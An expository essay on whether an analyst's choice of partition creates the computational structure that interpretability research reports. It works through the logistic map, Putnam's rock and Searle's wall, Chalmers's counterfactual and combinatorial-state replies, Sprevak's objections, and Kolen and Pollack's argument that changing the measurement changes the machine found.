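# Does the analyst's discretization create the structure that interpretability finds?

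## States, partitions and what it means to say that a network runs an algorithm

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Anyone who has the weights can compute every number inside the network, but researchers want a shorter description, and they mostly borrow their descriptions from computer science. They report, for example, that one network passes through the states of a small machine, or that another compares two inputs and stores the result. These descriptions use a few discrete states or variables, while the activity inside a network is a long list of numbers that can vary continuously. Someone therefore has to decide which of the infinitely many patterns of activity count as the same state.

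Some philosophers and computer scientists suspect that this decision determines too much of what the analyst finds. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1990 argued that if the choice is free enough, people can read almost any computation into almost any physical object. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, added that changing how an observer measures a system can change the kind of machine the observer finds. A related theorem from 2025 applies to methods that interpretability researchers use now. Whether these arguments undermine what researchers report about real networks depends on exactly what each one proves, which takes a few definitions to state.

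### Systems, cells and machines

A *dynamical system* is a set of possible states plus a rule that gives the next state from the present state and any current input. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and feeds its own activity back into itself, is a dynamical system. Its state is the list of its activation values, and its weights determine the rule.

A *partition*, or discretization, divides the system's continuous state space into finitely many cells, and the analyst treats each cell as one state or symbol. Recording the symbol of the cell the system occupies at each step produces a symbol sequence. Symbolic dynamics is the study of such sequences, and *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (2026) traces its theory to work by Morse and Hedlund in 1938.

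A *finite automaton* is a machine with finitely many states and a table that gives the next state, and any output, for each state and input. For example, a two-state automaton can track whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. Its states are "even" and "odd". An input of 1 switches the state, an input of 0 leaves it unchanged, and the output is the name of the current state.

In automata theory, two input histories share a state if and only if they give the same outputs for all future inputs. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* took this as the standard that any attempt to find an automaton inside a network should meet. The histories 0110 and 11 share a state because the machine has received two 1s in each case, and its outputs will agree whatever comes next. The history 1 belongs to a different state because the next output will differ. Sorting all possible histories this way leaves two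 classes, so the machine needs exactly two states. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that, for machines that accept or reject strings, a finite automaton can do the job exactly when this sorting leaves finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton has one state per class and is unique apart from the names of the states.

For processes that involve chance, *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) puts two pasts in the same "causal state" when every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. A run of coin flips therefore has a single state, because past flips don't change the probabilities of future ones.

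These definitions depend only on a machine's inputs and outputs, not its internals, so fixing the inputs and outputs determines the number of states. In a continuous system, however, the partition often defines the outputs.

### One system, two machines

The rule x → 4x(1 − x) is a version of the logistic map, a standard example in the study of chaos. It turns any number between 0 and 1 into a number in the same range, with no chance and no input. We start it at 0.2 and cut the range in two, calling the lower cell A and the upper cell B. The values below are rounded, and the two bottom rows differ only in where the cut falls.

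| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.922 | 0.289 | 0.822 | 0.585 | 0.971 |
| Cut at 0.5 | A | B | B | A | B | B | B |
| Cut at 0.75 | A | A | B | A | B | A | B |

Over long runs, from almost any starting value, the cut at 0.5 gives a sequence that looks like a fair coin. A change of variable from *Logistic Map*, a paper on random number generation, shows why. It replaces x with (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is between 0 and 180 degrees. Each step of the rule then doubles θ, and any result above 180 folds back (200 degrees counts as 160, because the two have the same cosine). The cut at 0.5 falls at 90 degrees. Doubling stretches the A cell, 0 to 90, evenly over the whole range, and doubling and folding do the same to the B cell. Whichever cells the system has visited, the next angle is equally likely to fall on either side of the cut, so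 past symbols don't help predict the next one. Every history therefore shares one state, and the machine is a one-state coin-flipper.

With the cut at 0.75, by contrast, B can never come twice in a row, because 4x(1 − x) is below 0.75 whenever x is above it. After a B, the next symbol must be A, but after an A it need not be, so the machine needs at least two states. Two are enough, because after an A the next symbol is A or B with equal odds, whatever came earlier. This cut falls at 120 degrees. Angles from 0 to 60 double into the A cell, angles from 60 to 120 land in the B cell, and both ranges spread evenly over the cell they reach. Jurgens and Crutchfield list this pattern, in which one symbol never appears twice in a row, as the "golden mean" process, also with two causal states.

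The two rows describe the same system but give different machines, and the less informative cut gives the larger one. The cut at 0.75 gives two states but loses information. For example, the values 0.4 and 0.6 both start in A under this cut and both go to 0.96 at the next step, so their symbol sequences are identical. The cut at 0.5 gives only one state, but it separates these two values at the first symbol. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (2022) notes that the partition at 0.5 is a *generating* partition of this map, which means in effect that a complete symbol sequence picks out a single starting value.

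The number of states is not a reliable measure of how complicated a system is. Kolen and Pollack warn against a related mistake, noting that a constant sequence and a completely random one both need just one state. Both cuts also give probabilistic machines, although the rule itself is deterministic. Kolen uses the same map, cut at 0.5, to show how a deterministic system can look random after discretization.

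### What an interpretability claim asserts

To say that a system runs an automaton, an analyst needs an *implementation map*: a rule that assigns the system's states to the states of the machine. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, early accounts of computation asked only that such a map exist and that the system's transitions mirror the machine's. In symbols, let F give the system's next state and T the machine's. The map m has to satisfy

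m(F(x, u)) = T(m(x), u)

for each system state x and input u. Let the system take a step and then translate, or translate first and then look up the table: the answer should be the same.

The strength of this requirement depends on which states and inputs "each" covers. A weak version requires the equation to hold only for those that came up in one recorded run, and Putnam's theorem relies on this version. The *counterfactual condition* requires the equation to hold also for states and inputs that did not occur.

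Claims about present-day networks more often concern variables than whole-machine states, but they have the same form, namely that certain internal states play the role of certain variables. Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. An obvious algorithm uses one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and a third for whether those two answers agree.

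They then write down a network for the task. One internal unit holds the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, or zero if it does not. Another does the same with the inputs swapped. The two units are therefore equal, both at zero, exactly when the inputs match. The implementation map gives the algorithm's first variable the value 1 when the units are equal and 0 when they are not. This part of the claim is only that these two units play the role of that variable. That is more than a correlation, because forcing the units to new values should change the output as the algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction is based on this idea.

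The map also discretizes activations by assigning the single value "different" to the pairs (0.3, 0), (7, 0) and (0, 2.6). This division is easy to defend because the people who chose it also built the network. In a trained network, nobody designed the units, so the analyst has to search for a way to divide the activations.

Some analysts partition a network's states explicitly. Kolen describes researchers in the early 1990s who recorded the internal states of recurrent networks, grouped nearby ones with a clustering algorithm, and treated each cluster as a state of an automaton. Other analysts partition the states less explicitly with a threshold, counting some quantity inside the network as "on" above a certain value and "off" below it. After finding a cell of the partition, the analyst labels it "negation" or "French text", and readers take the label to describe everything in it.

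Before making any of these choices, the analyst picks which quantities to look at, and this choice is the least visible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the variables of interest are generally not single neurons or weights. Researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that has learned to generalise already contains a structure, which they call its "ur-explanation", so they do not conclude that researchers make the variables up. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Matching the outputs is not enough. If they are right, a partition can misdescribe the structure of a network. The arguments from Putnam onwards challenge the assumption that the network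 already contains such a structure.

### Three theses

People tend to conflate three claims in these arguments: that the analyst chooses the description, that several descriptions fit the same system, and that any description fits. Each can sound like a stronger version of the one before, but they have very different consequences for an interpretability result.

The analyst does choose the description, but that alone is harmless. Kolen and Pollack point out that measurements have to be discrete because people have to write them down, so nobody avoids discretizing. This applies to thermometers too. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) give the example of a transistor. Engineers decide which voltages count as "high", but the device then determines whether a given voltage opens the gate. Likewise, an analyst can cut the logistic map at 0.75 but cannot then make B follow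 B.

The logistic map also supports the claim that several descriptions can fit the same system. The coin-flipper and the two-state machine are each correct about their own symbols, and they do not contradict each other. Such descriptions can still be refuted. If someone proposed the no-two-Bs machine for the cut at 0.5, the table would show it to be wrong by the third symbol. But an analyst cannot properly speak of *the* automaton that a system runs without naming a partition, and papers that report a number of states, or "the" algorithm, can easily leave the partition unstated.

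Kolen and Pollack conclude that a physical system's computational complexity emerges from the interaction between its dynamics and an observer's measurement, rather than being intrinsic to the system. On this view, the dynamics still partly determine the complexity. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen goes further and attributes the very equivalence of a dynamical system to a finite automaton to the researcher's bias. His examples don't support that stronger claim, because they show that different partitions yield different machines, but not that any machine one likes can be obtained from some partition.

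An interpretability result would be empty only if any description fit any network. If every network ran every algorithm, finding that a particular network runs a particular algorithm would rule nothing out. Geiger and colleagues, who defend the search for algorithms in networks, accept that their own definition implies this under mild conditions if nothing limits the maps an analyst may use.

The claim is plainly true of bare labels. Renaming cells A and B "cat" and "dog" changes no measurement. Ma and Kanai repeat an example in which one voltage trace can represent Beethoven's Fifth or a series of stock prices, depending on who assigns the symbols. They fully accept the point about labels but deny that it extends to partitions. They argue that a choice of cells, unlike a choice of labels, can be wrong about the system, because it leads to predictions about the effects of interventions, and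 those predictions can fail. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), an argument against machine consciousness, takes the opposite view. It holds that the partitioning is itself a mapmaker's work, and that there is no computation without an experiencing agent to divide continuous physics into a finite alphabet.

The main question is whether choosing cells is more like naming or more like measuring. In the logistic example it looks like measuring, because the cut was set before the run and never moved. An analyst who can draw the cells after the run has much more freedom. The seven values in the table are all different, so the analyst can draw a small cell around each one and choose its letter, which makes any seven-letter sequence possible.

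## How a mapping made after the fact fits any automaton to any system

Hilary Putnam applied this freedom to ordinary objects in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem* quotes his claim that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton." An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, so the claim covers nearly everything. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) reproduces the full theorem, which is a little narrower because it covers only automata without inputs or outputs. According to the theorem, an ordinary open system will go through any chosen number of steps of any such automaton in any chosen stretch of time.

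Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have the right functional organization. Many functionalists take that to mean running the right computation. If a rock runs every automaton, it also runs whichever one they think is enough for a mind.

### The rock from 12:00 to 12:07

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through Putnam's proof in detail. The machine alternates forever between two states, A and B. The system is a rock, and the time runs from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's *maximal state* at any moment is its complete physical condition, down to the last particle. The construction has four steps.

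1. Divide the time into seven intervals of a minute each, the first starting at 12:00 and the last at 12:06.
2. For each interval, collect all the maximal states that the rock passes through. This gives seven regions of the rock's state space, s1 to s7.
3. Let *a* be the state of being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and let *b* be the state of being in s2, s4 or s6. Philosophers call these *disjunctive* states, because an "or" holds them together.
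4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B.

Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, which map to ABABABA. The same method works for any other automaton. To fit one that runs ABCABCA, the analyst groups s1, s4 and s7 as A, s2 and s5 as B, and s3 and s6 as C.

The proof requires that the seven regions not overlap. If the rock returned at 12:01 to a maximal state it had been in at 12:00, that state would belong to both *a* and *b*, and the map would give it two letters. Putnam rules this out with a Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, under which an ordinary system is in different maximal states at different times. He argues that this holds because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks keep reaching the system. Chalmers suspects that such signals might sometimes cancel out, but he grants the principle because a theorem about every noncyclic system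 would be striking enough.

Putnam's other premise, the Principle of Physical Continuity, helps him argue that state *a* causes state *b* and doesn't merely come before it. He imagines a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in state *a* at some moment and knows the conditions at its boundary. This being can use continuity to work out the rock's exact state, then use the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at later times to work out everything the rock does next. Chalmers objects that these later conditions, such as whatever hits the rock during the next minute, help to fix its next state, so a being who knows them in advance hasn't shown that state *a* was enough to bring about state *b*.

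Chalmers doesn't rely on the common first objection that *a* and *b* are absurdly artificial states, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Disjunctions alone are not the problem either. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that a rock's net electric charge is also a disjunctive state, since a huge number of unconnected microscopic arrangements give the same charge. Putnam's states also don't change with time, contrary to another complaint. The analyst uses clock times only to pick out the regions, which are then fixed sets of physical states.

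### Searle's wall

John Searle argued in 1990 that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor of the time. He claimed more generally that, for any program, any sufficiently complex object has some description under which it implements that program. He concluded that computational descriptions are observer-relative.

Searle offers much less argument than Putnam. In Sprevak's retelling, which replaces WordStar with Microsoft Word, a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, so some pattern of activity in the wall almost certainly has the same structure as the electrical activity in a computer running Word. Sprevak objects that nobody has shown that the pattern exists, and that an argument from the number of atoms applies only to large objects. Putnam avoids both problems because he constructs the pattern himself and needs only a system whose state doesn't repeat.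 But his theorem doesn't cover Searle's example, because it applies only to machines without inputs or outputs, and a word processor takes keystrokes and produces text.

Chalmers accepts a weak version of Searle's conclusion, that most systems implement more than one automaton, so an observer can choose which one to describe. He holds that whether the chosen description fits the system is still an objective matter.

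### What one run leaves out

Chalmers's main reply to Putnam is the counterfactual condition. To implement an automaton, a system has to make the right transition whenever it is in a given state, however it got there. Putnam's rock made the right transitions between 12:00 and 12:07, but his proof doesn't establish what it would have done in other circumstances.

The logistic map shows how badly such a construction can fail outside the recorded run. For the earlier seven-value run from 0.2, an analyst who wants ABABABA can draw a cell extending 0.03 to either side of each value and label the cells A and B in turn. This fits the run perfectly. But if the system starts at 0.205, well inside the first A cell, it goes to 0.652, then 0.908, then 0.335. The first two values fall in a B cell and an A cell, as they should. The third should be close to 0.289 but falls in none of the cells, so the alternation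 breaks down at the third step.

A rock has the same problem, since it is by definition open to its surroundings. If conditions had been slightly different at 12:01, something might have knocked it out of state *b*. So even the transitions it did make are unreliable.

Putnam's map has a separate problem with transitions that the rock never made. Suppose the machine's table also contains the entries C → D and D → E. A run that alternates between A and B never uses them, and Putnam's map assigns no physical states to C, D or E. Assigning some of the rock's unused states at random wouldn't help, because there is no reason to expect the rock to go from the "C" states to the "D" states. Chalmers credits Joseph O'Rourke with the observation that Putnam's rock reproduces a trace of the automaton (the states it passes through on one occasion), but an automaton is more than a single trace.

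Putnam anticipated roughly this objection. He replied that claims about what would have happened depend on how similar we judge other possible worlds to be to ours, and that such judgements are even vaguer than the idea of implementation. That may be a fair reply to claims like "if the rock had not been in *a*, it would not have gone into *b*". But Chalmers needs only that the system go into *b* in all, or perhaps most, of the situations where it is in *a*. This is the ordinary requirement that a transition be lawful, just as gravity would not be a law if it held only from 12:00 to 12:07 today.

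The counterfactual condition creates a problem in the philosophy of mind. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that it lets two systems differ in what they compute while they are doing exactly the same thing. Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that this can't be right for conscious experience. If an idle part of a system would have become active only under other circumstances, it is hard to see how blocking it could change what the system feels now. Interpretability researchers can largely ignore this problem because they study a network on some inputs to learn what it will do on others, so the counterfactuals are what they want to know about.

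### A clock and a dial

Many philosophers thought that the counterfactual condition defeated Putnam's argument, and according to Sprevak, Chalmers had earlier written as if it did. But in the 1996 paper, Chalmers repairs the argument so that it meets the condition. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes the repair, an analyst who may define states arbitrarily can map the counterfactual structure as well.

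The construction uses two parts of the system, a clock and a dial. A *clock* is any part that reliably passes through a sequence of distinct states, whatever happens around it. A *dial* is any part that can be in many different states and stays in whichever one it is put. Marks on a rock would serve as a dial. The system is in state [i, j] when the clock reads i and the dial is at j. It reliably goes from [1, 1] to [2, 1], then to [3, 1], and so on. If the dial is at 2 instead, the system goes from [1, 2] to [2, 2], then to [3, 2].

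Suppose an automaton has three states and the table A → B, B → A, C → A. If it starts in A, it alternates between A and B and never visits C. The analyst fills in the first row below by running the automaton from A. Since C doesn't appear in that row, the analyst starts the second row with C and runs the automaton from there.

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 1 | A | B | A | B |
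| Dial 2 | C | A | B | A |

Each letter now stands for a disjunctive state. A, for example, covers [1, 1], [3, 1], [2, 2] and [4, 2]. Moving one place to the right from any cell of the table changes the letter as the automaton requires. This also holds in the second row, although the dial stayed at 1 throughout. If somebody had turned it to 2 before the start, the system would have begun in C and gone to A. The transitions are reliable because the clock is reliable, and every state of the automaton has physical states assigned to it, so neither of Chalmers's objections to the rock applies here.

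The last column has nothing to its right, so the map doesn't specify what follows [4, 1]. Chalmers avoids this problem by assuming a clock with infinitely many states, which he thinks most continuous systems probably contain. He concludes that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Sprevak adds that almost every system anyone cares about has both, and that adding a wristwatch would supply them where they were missing.

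Chalmers attributes this result to the simplicity of automata without inputs, and he doesn't conclude that implementation is empty. In such an automaton, each state has exactly one successor, so the table amounts to a few chains of states that end in loops. A clock and a dial already have that much structure. Interpretability researchers usually study networks that respond to inputs, so this result alone does little to undermine their findings.

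### A memory of the inputs

If the automaton takes inputs, a state can have several successors, so mapping the clock's states to the automaton's no longer works. The clock moves from 1 to 2 whatever the input, but the automaton may go to different states after a 0 and after a 1.

Putnam saw that he couldn't extend his universal theorem to automata with inputs and outputs, because a system can implement one only if it has suitable inputs and outputs itself. Sprevak distinguishes two readings of this requirement. On the weak reading, some map from physical events at the system's edge to the automaton's inputs and outputs is enough. This excludes almost nothing, because a thin layer around a rock is itself an open system, so Putnam's method works on it too. On the strong reading, the inputs and outputs must be of the right physical kind, such as key presses and written text, so a wall doesn't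 qualify.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also relies on outputs to answer Putnam. It measures intelligence partly by how many independent outputs a system produces in response to distinct inputs, where two outputs are independent only if knowing one helps little in describing the other. Relabelling a wall's states creates no such outputs, so the wall scores about zero. The answer works for behaviour, but it does not address what happens inside a system that behaves correctly.

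Putnam's fallback claim about those systems was that anything with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. If so, functionalism reduces to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of behaving in certain ways. His argument again follows a single run, so it fails for the same reason as before. Chalmers repairs this one too, by adding an *input memory*, a part of the system that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a tape that records every input.

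A parity automaton tracks whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. Suppose it prints 0 at every step, whatever its state. A second device also prints 0 at every step, and it records its inputs on a tape. An analyst can map every tape with an even number of 1s to "even" and every other tape to "odd". If the tape reads 011 and a 1 arrives, the tape becomes 0111, and the mapped state correctly changes from "even" to "odd". The same holds for every tape and every input, including those that never occur, so the device implements the parity automaton under this map. However, the device only stores symbols, and whoever applies the map has to count the 1s.

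Without the tape, the construction would fail. A device that prints 0 and keeps no record is in the same state after a 0 as after a 1, so that state would have to map to both "even" and "odd".

Chalmers compares two automata. One prints zero whatever input it receives. The other receives a number, goes through a long computation to test whether it is prime, and prints zero either way. Because they behave identically, the first implements the second if it is given a tape to record its inputs and a dial to cover states that the second never reaches from its usual starting point. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but says that we seem to have to accept it. It would also mean that any two people who behave alike are mentally alike, so long as each carries a video camera to record inputs and a dial.

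The tape has no effect on what the device prints. In a genuine primality tester that always prints zero, the long calculation has no effect on the output either. Chalmers doubts that requiring this kind of effect would work as a condition for what counts.

He also gives a shorter route from functionalism to behaviourism, which Putnam missed. Any two automata with the same input-output behaviour reduce to the same smallest automaton, as Myhill and Nerode's sorting of histories shows. Both zero-printing machines, for example, reduce to a single state. If a system's mental properties depend only on the simplest automaton that accounts for its behaviour, and any extra structure is an irrelevant detail of implementation, then two systems that behave alike can't differ mentally. To avoid this conclusion, someone has to say that the extra structure matters or give up describing minds as finite automata.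 Interpretability researchers are committed to saying that the extra structure matters, since they look inside a network to find out how it produces behaviour that is already observable from outside.

### States made of parts

Chalmers replaces finite automata with *combinatorial-state automata*, or CSAs, because a finite automaton's states are labels with no internal structure, whereas the state of a computer or a brain is made up of the states of many parts. A CSA's state is a list of values, one for each component, and its table gives each component's next value in terms of the current values of all the components and any input. To implement a CSA, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and its transitions must follow the table for every combination of values.

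A small example shows why a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) is harder to fake. Suppose a CSA has two components, X and Y, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, X becomes 1 if the two values differed and 0 if they matched, while Y takes X's old value. Starting from X = 1 and Y = 0, the machine goes to (1, 1), then (0, 1), then back to (1, 0). An analyst can reproduce this run with two clocks in separate boxes. The first clock passes through p1, p2, p3, which the analyst reads as X = 1, 1, 0. The second passes through q1, q2, q3, which the analyst reads as Y = 0, 1, 1.

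If the first clock is then set to p1 and the second to q2, the analyst's map gives X = 1 and Y = 1, so X should become 0. But the first clock always moves from p1 to p2, which also maps to X = 1. The map fails because X has to respond to Y, and the first clock doesn't respond to anything.

Giving every component an input memory fails in the same way, because each component would record the inputs but not the state of its neighbours. Chalmers found that one kind of false implementation still qualifies, in which every component records, at each step, the input and the complete previous contents of all the components. Each possible past then puts every component in a different state, so the analyst can assign values as freely as before. With three components, though, the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the system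 would soon be larger than the known universe.

Chalmers is content that no physically possible system will pass in this way, but it bothers him that an imaginary one would. He suggests requiring either a single uniform causal mechanism behind each transition or that the recorded contents be causally relevant to what the system does. He doesn't see how to spell out either requirement and leaves doing so as a challenge.

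Chalmers's size limit also assumes that storing more possibilities takes more room. That is true of physical devices, but in mathematics a single real number has unlimited digits, and interleaving the digits of three real numbers makes a fourth from which all three can be recovered. A component that holds a real number could therefore record everything without growing. Mathematical models of neural networks usually treat activations as real numbers, so the limit need not apply to a theorem about the models, even though it applies to the chips that run them. Geiger and colleagues ask whether Chalmers's components solve the triviality problem, and they take a 2025 theorem about neural networks by Sutter and colleagues as a reason to think the problem remains.

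### Sprevak's objections

Sprevak argues that switching from finite automata to CSAs achieves nothing without the requirement of distinct regions. You can pack a CSA's list of values into a single number by raising the first prime to the power of the first value, the second prime to the power of the second, and so on, then multiplying the results. The values (2, 1) become 2² × 3¹ = 12, and factoring 12 gives them back. A CSA is then just a finite automaton in another notation, and Chalmers has already conceded that finite automata are too easy to implement. Chalmers agrees that he needs some condition like the distinct-regions requirement. He shows that if a component's value may depend on an arbitrary map of the whole system, any system that implements the corresponding finite automaton also implements the CSA.

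The argument therefore depends on what makes components independent. Sprevak thinks that distinct regions are the wrong criterion, because real machines work without them. Radio signals at different frequencies share the same space, and so did the pulses in the mercury delay lines of early computers, which the machine distinguished by their timing. Chalmers had himself raised the similar case of a computer that moves data around its memory and tracks it with pointers.

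This half of the objection also applies directly to neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observed that the variables of interest are generally not single neurons. Requiring every variable to have its own set of neurons would therefore rule out many serious hypotheses along with the contrived ones.

Sprevak also argues that requiring the parts of a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) to map to distinct regions isn't sufficient to rule out arbitrary mappings. In any open system, one can choose several neighbouring regions, and by Putnam's theorem each region implements any automaton one likes. On the weak reading of inputs and outputs, which allows any mapping, whatever happens at the borders can count as input and output. Each region then counts as responding to its neighbours, and together the regions go through the states of any CSA.

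This works for a single run, as the two clocks showed. Sprevak adds that it is not hard to give the transitions counterfactual force, but he doesn't show how, and the clock example suggests it is harder than he allows. If p1 leads to p2 whatever the second clock is doing, X doesn't respond to Y, however we interpret the border. The border has to carry a physical influence that leaves the first region in a different state for each state of the second. A system whose regions did this for every combination of states would be Chalmers's exploding system. Sprevak has shown that requiring distinct regions doesn't rule out after-the-fact mappings without the counterfactual condition, but he hasn't shown that the two requirements together fail for systems of a realistic size.

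Chalmers claims that a CSA can describe any kind of computer. Sprevak replies that the translation loses distinctions that computer scientists care about. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape of data, and to get from square 1 to square 15,000 it has to pass over every square in between. In a CSA, the head and the tape become entries in the same long list, and any entry can affect any other at once. Labels can restore the lost distinctions, but different kinds of computer need different and incompatible labels. Sprevak also asks what sort of thing a mapping is and whether it might depend on minds. If it does, explaining the mind in terms of computation would be circular. The loss of distinctions should worry anyone who says that a network contains a particular *kind* of machine. It matters less for the claim that certain parts of a network play the role of certain variables,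 since that claim is already about components and their values.

Sprevak still thinks Chalmers was right to ask for independent components, and suggests defining independence by what the components represent. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* instead proposes criteria based on information. *Computation in Context* (2024) finds no clear winner among the replies to Putnam and Searle, and argues that computation is not trivial once the context settles how to regard a system.

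### Counting what the counterfactual condition lets through

Since Chalmers's clock and dial argument, philosophers have mostly regarded the counterfactual condition as too weak. Counting how many automata the condition admits gives some reason to think they gave up on it too soon.

A ten-state automaton with two possible inputs has a table of twenty entries, one for each combination of state and input. Each entry can be any of the ten states, so there are 10²⁰ possible tables. If the analyst only has to match one recorded run of a system with ten distinguishable states, and no state repeats in that run, every one of those tables will fit. The counterfactual condition requires the match to hold for every state and input, so each map from the system's states to the automaton's states fixes the entire table. There are only 3,628,800 ways to pair ten states with ten states, so the system implements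 fewer than four in every hundred trillion of the possible automata, and these are all the same machine with its states renamed.

An interpretability finding is informative if it rules out most of the alternatives, even when a few others remain. A strict critic may object that a tiny fraction of an enormous number can still be a large number, and that a good account should leave one automaton or close to one, but that standard is too demanding for interpretability.

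A more serious limitation is that the bound depends on the system not having many more states than the automaton. Suppose the system has 1,000 states and the automaton has two. With two inputs there are just 16 possible tables, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign the system's states to the automaton's. Most of those assignments will violate the counterfactual condition, but counting no longer rules out any of the 16 tables. Chalmers's input memory is the extreme case because it has unlimited states. Claims about trained networks are closer to this extreme. A network with thousands of activations has vastly more possible states than the small automaton or three-variable algorithm reportedly found in it, so the count provides very little support for those reports.

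## How changing the measurement changes the machine that is found

Kolen and Pollack argue, in a 1993 paper and a longer version from 1995, that swapping one reasonable measuring device for another can change the kind of machine an analyst finds. The analyst picks each device in advance and keeps it fixed, and the device can be as ordinary as a sensor that reports which side of a line a dot is on. Putnam's rock and Chalmers's tape, by contrast, run arbitrary automata only because an analyst assigns their states after working out what they will do.

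Kolen and Pollack were criticizing a habit in cognitive science of inferring complex machinery from complex behaviour. Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that finite automata are too weak to describe English, and many researchers inferred that the mind contains something stronger. But researchers have to transcribe speech into phonemes or words before they can fit a grammar to it, and Kolen and Pollack suspected that this step affects what kind of machine they infer.

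### Number of states and class of language

"Complexity" can mean the number of distinct states a system appears to pass through, which Kolen and Pollack call its "complexion". It can also mean the kind of memory a machine would need to produce the sequence of symbols recorded from the system.

The number of apparent states can change with how often the analyst looks, even when every record is accurate. Suppose an analyst watches a white dot on a wheel that turns at a steady speed, looking at regular intervals and writing r if the dot is in the right half and l if it is in the left. With 20 looks a turn, the record is ten r's then ten l's, repeated, and the smallest automaton that produces it is a loop of 20 states. With four looks a turn, the record is rrll, repeated, and the loop has four states. With one look a turn, the record is the same letter forever, and the automaton needs only one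 state.

Kolen and Pollack give this little weight, because anyone can increase the number of states found in any object by looking more closely. A rock that never changes at the everyday scale goes through countless states at the atomic scale, and Putnam's theorem relies on those states. Kolen and Pollack wanted to know whether a change of measurement can also alter the kind of memory required.

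Formal language theory classifies *languages*, meaning sets of strings, by the machines that can recognise them. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, give these definitions:

- A language is *regular* if a finite automaton can tell whether any given string belongs to it.
- It is *context-free* if a pushdown automaton can do so. This is a finite automaton with a stack of unlimited depth. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* compares the stack to trays in a cafeteria, where only the tray on top is within reach.
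- It is *context-sensitive* if a linear bounded automaton can do so. This machine reads and rewrites symbols on a tape, in either direction, but the stretch it writes on can be at most a fixed multiple of the input's length.

Each class contains the one before it, so the interesting question is always which is the smallest class that a language belongs to.

The language rⁿlⁿ consists of strings with any number of r's followed by the same number of l's. No finite automaton can recognise it. If an automaton has 50 states, two different counts of r's between 0 and 50 must leave it in the same state, and from then on it treats both strings identically. A pushdown automaton can recognise the language by adding a symbol to its stack for each r, removing one for each l, and accepting if the stack empties exactly at the end of the string.

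A machine with only a stack can't recognize the language rⁿcⁿlⁿ. If it adds a tray for each r, it can remove one for each c to check that the c's match the r's, but the stack is then empty and nothing remains to compare with the l's. Adding two trays for each r would only check that the c's and l's together number 2n, not that there are equally many of each. A machine with a tape can go back over the string and cross off one r, one c and one l on each pass.

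### The dot on the wheel

Suppose the wheel takes 20.3 sampling intervals to turn once. Each half-turn takes 10.15 intervals, so the analyst samples the dot in that half 10 or 11 times, depending on when the first sample falls. Kolen and Pollack call a run of r's followed by a run of l's a "sentence", so one turn makes one sentence.

If the analyst replaces the two halves with three equal cells, r, c and l, the dot crosses each cell in about 6.77 intervals, which gives 6 or 7 samples per crossing. The table shows ten consecutive turns of the wheel under both partitions, starting just after the dot enters r. Both records repeat after the tenth turn.

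| Turn | Two cells | Three cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r¹¹ l¹⁰ | r⁷ c⁷ l⁷ |
| 2 | r¹⁰ l¹⁰ | r⁷ c⁶ l⁷ |
| 3 | r¹⁰ l¹⁰ | r⁷ c⁷ l⁶ |
| 4 | r¹¹ l¹⁰ | r⁷ c⁷ l⁷ |
| 5 | r¹⁰ l¹⁰ | r⁶ c⁷ l⁷ |
| 6 | r¹⁰ l¹⁰ | r⁷ c⁷ l⁶ |
| 7 | r¹⁰ l¹¹ | r⁷ c⁷ l⁷ |
| 8 | r¹⁰ l¹⁰ | r⁶ c⁷ l⁷ |
| 9 | r¹⁰ l¹⁰ | r⁷ c⁶ l⁷ |
| 10 | r¹⁰ l¹⁰ | r⁷ c⁷ l⁶ |

Other speeds give longer or shorter runs, but the lengths of the runs within a turn never differ by more than one. Kolen and Pollack then pool the sentences from a population of wheels turning at different speeds, much as linguists describe English by pooling many speakers. With two cells, the pooled sentences are all the strings of the form rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹ and rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ. This language is context-free because checking that the two counts differ by at most one takes a stack, which a finite automaton lacks. With three cells, the sentences have the form rⁿcᵐlᵏ, with counts that differ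 by at most one, and the language is context-sensitive but not context-free.

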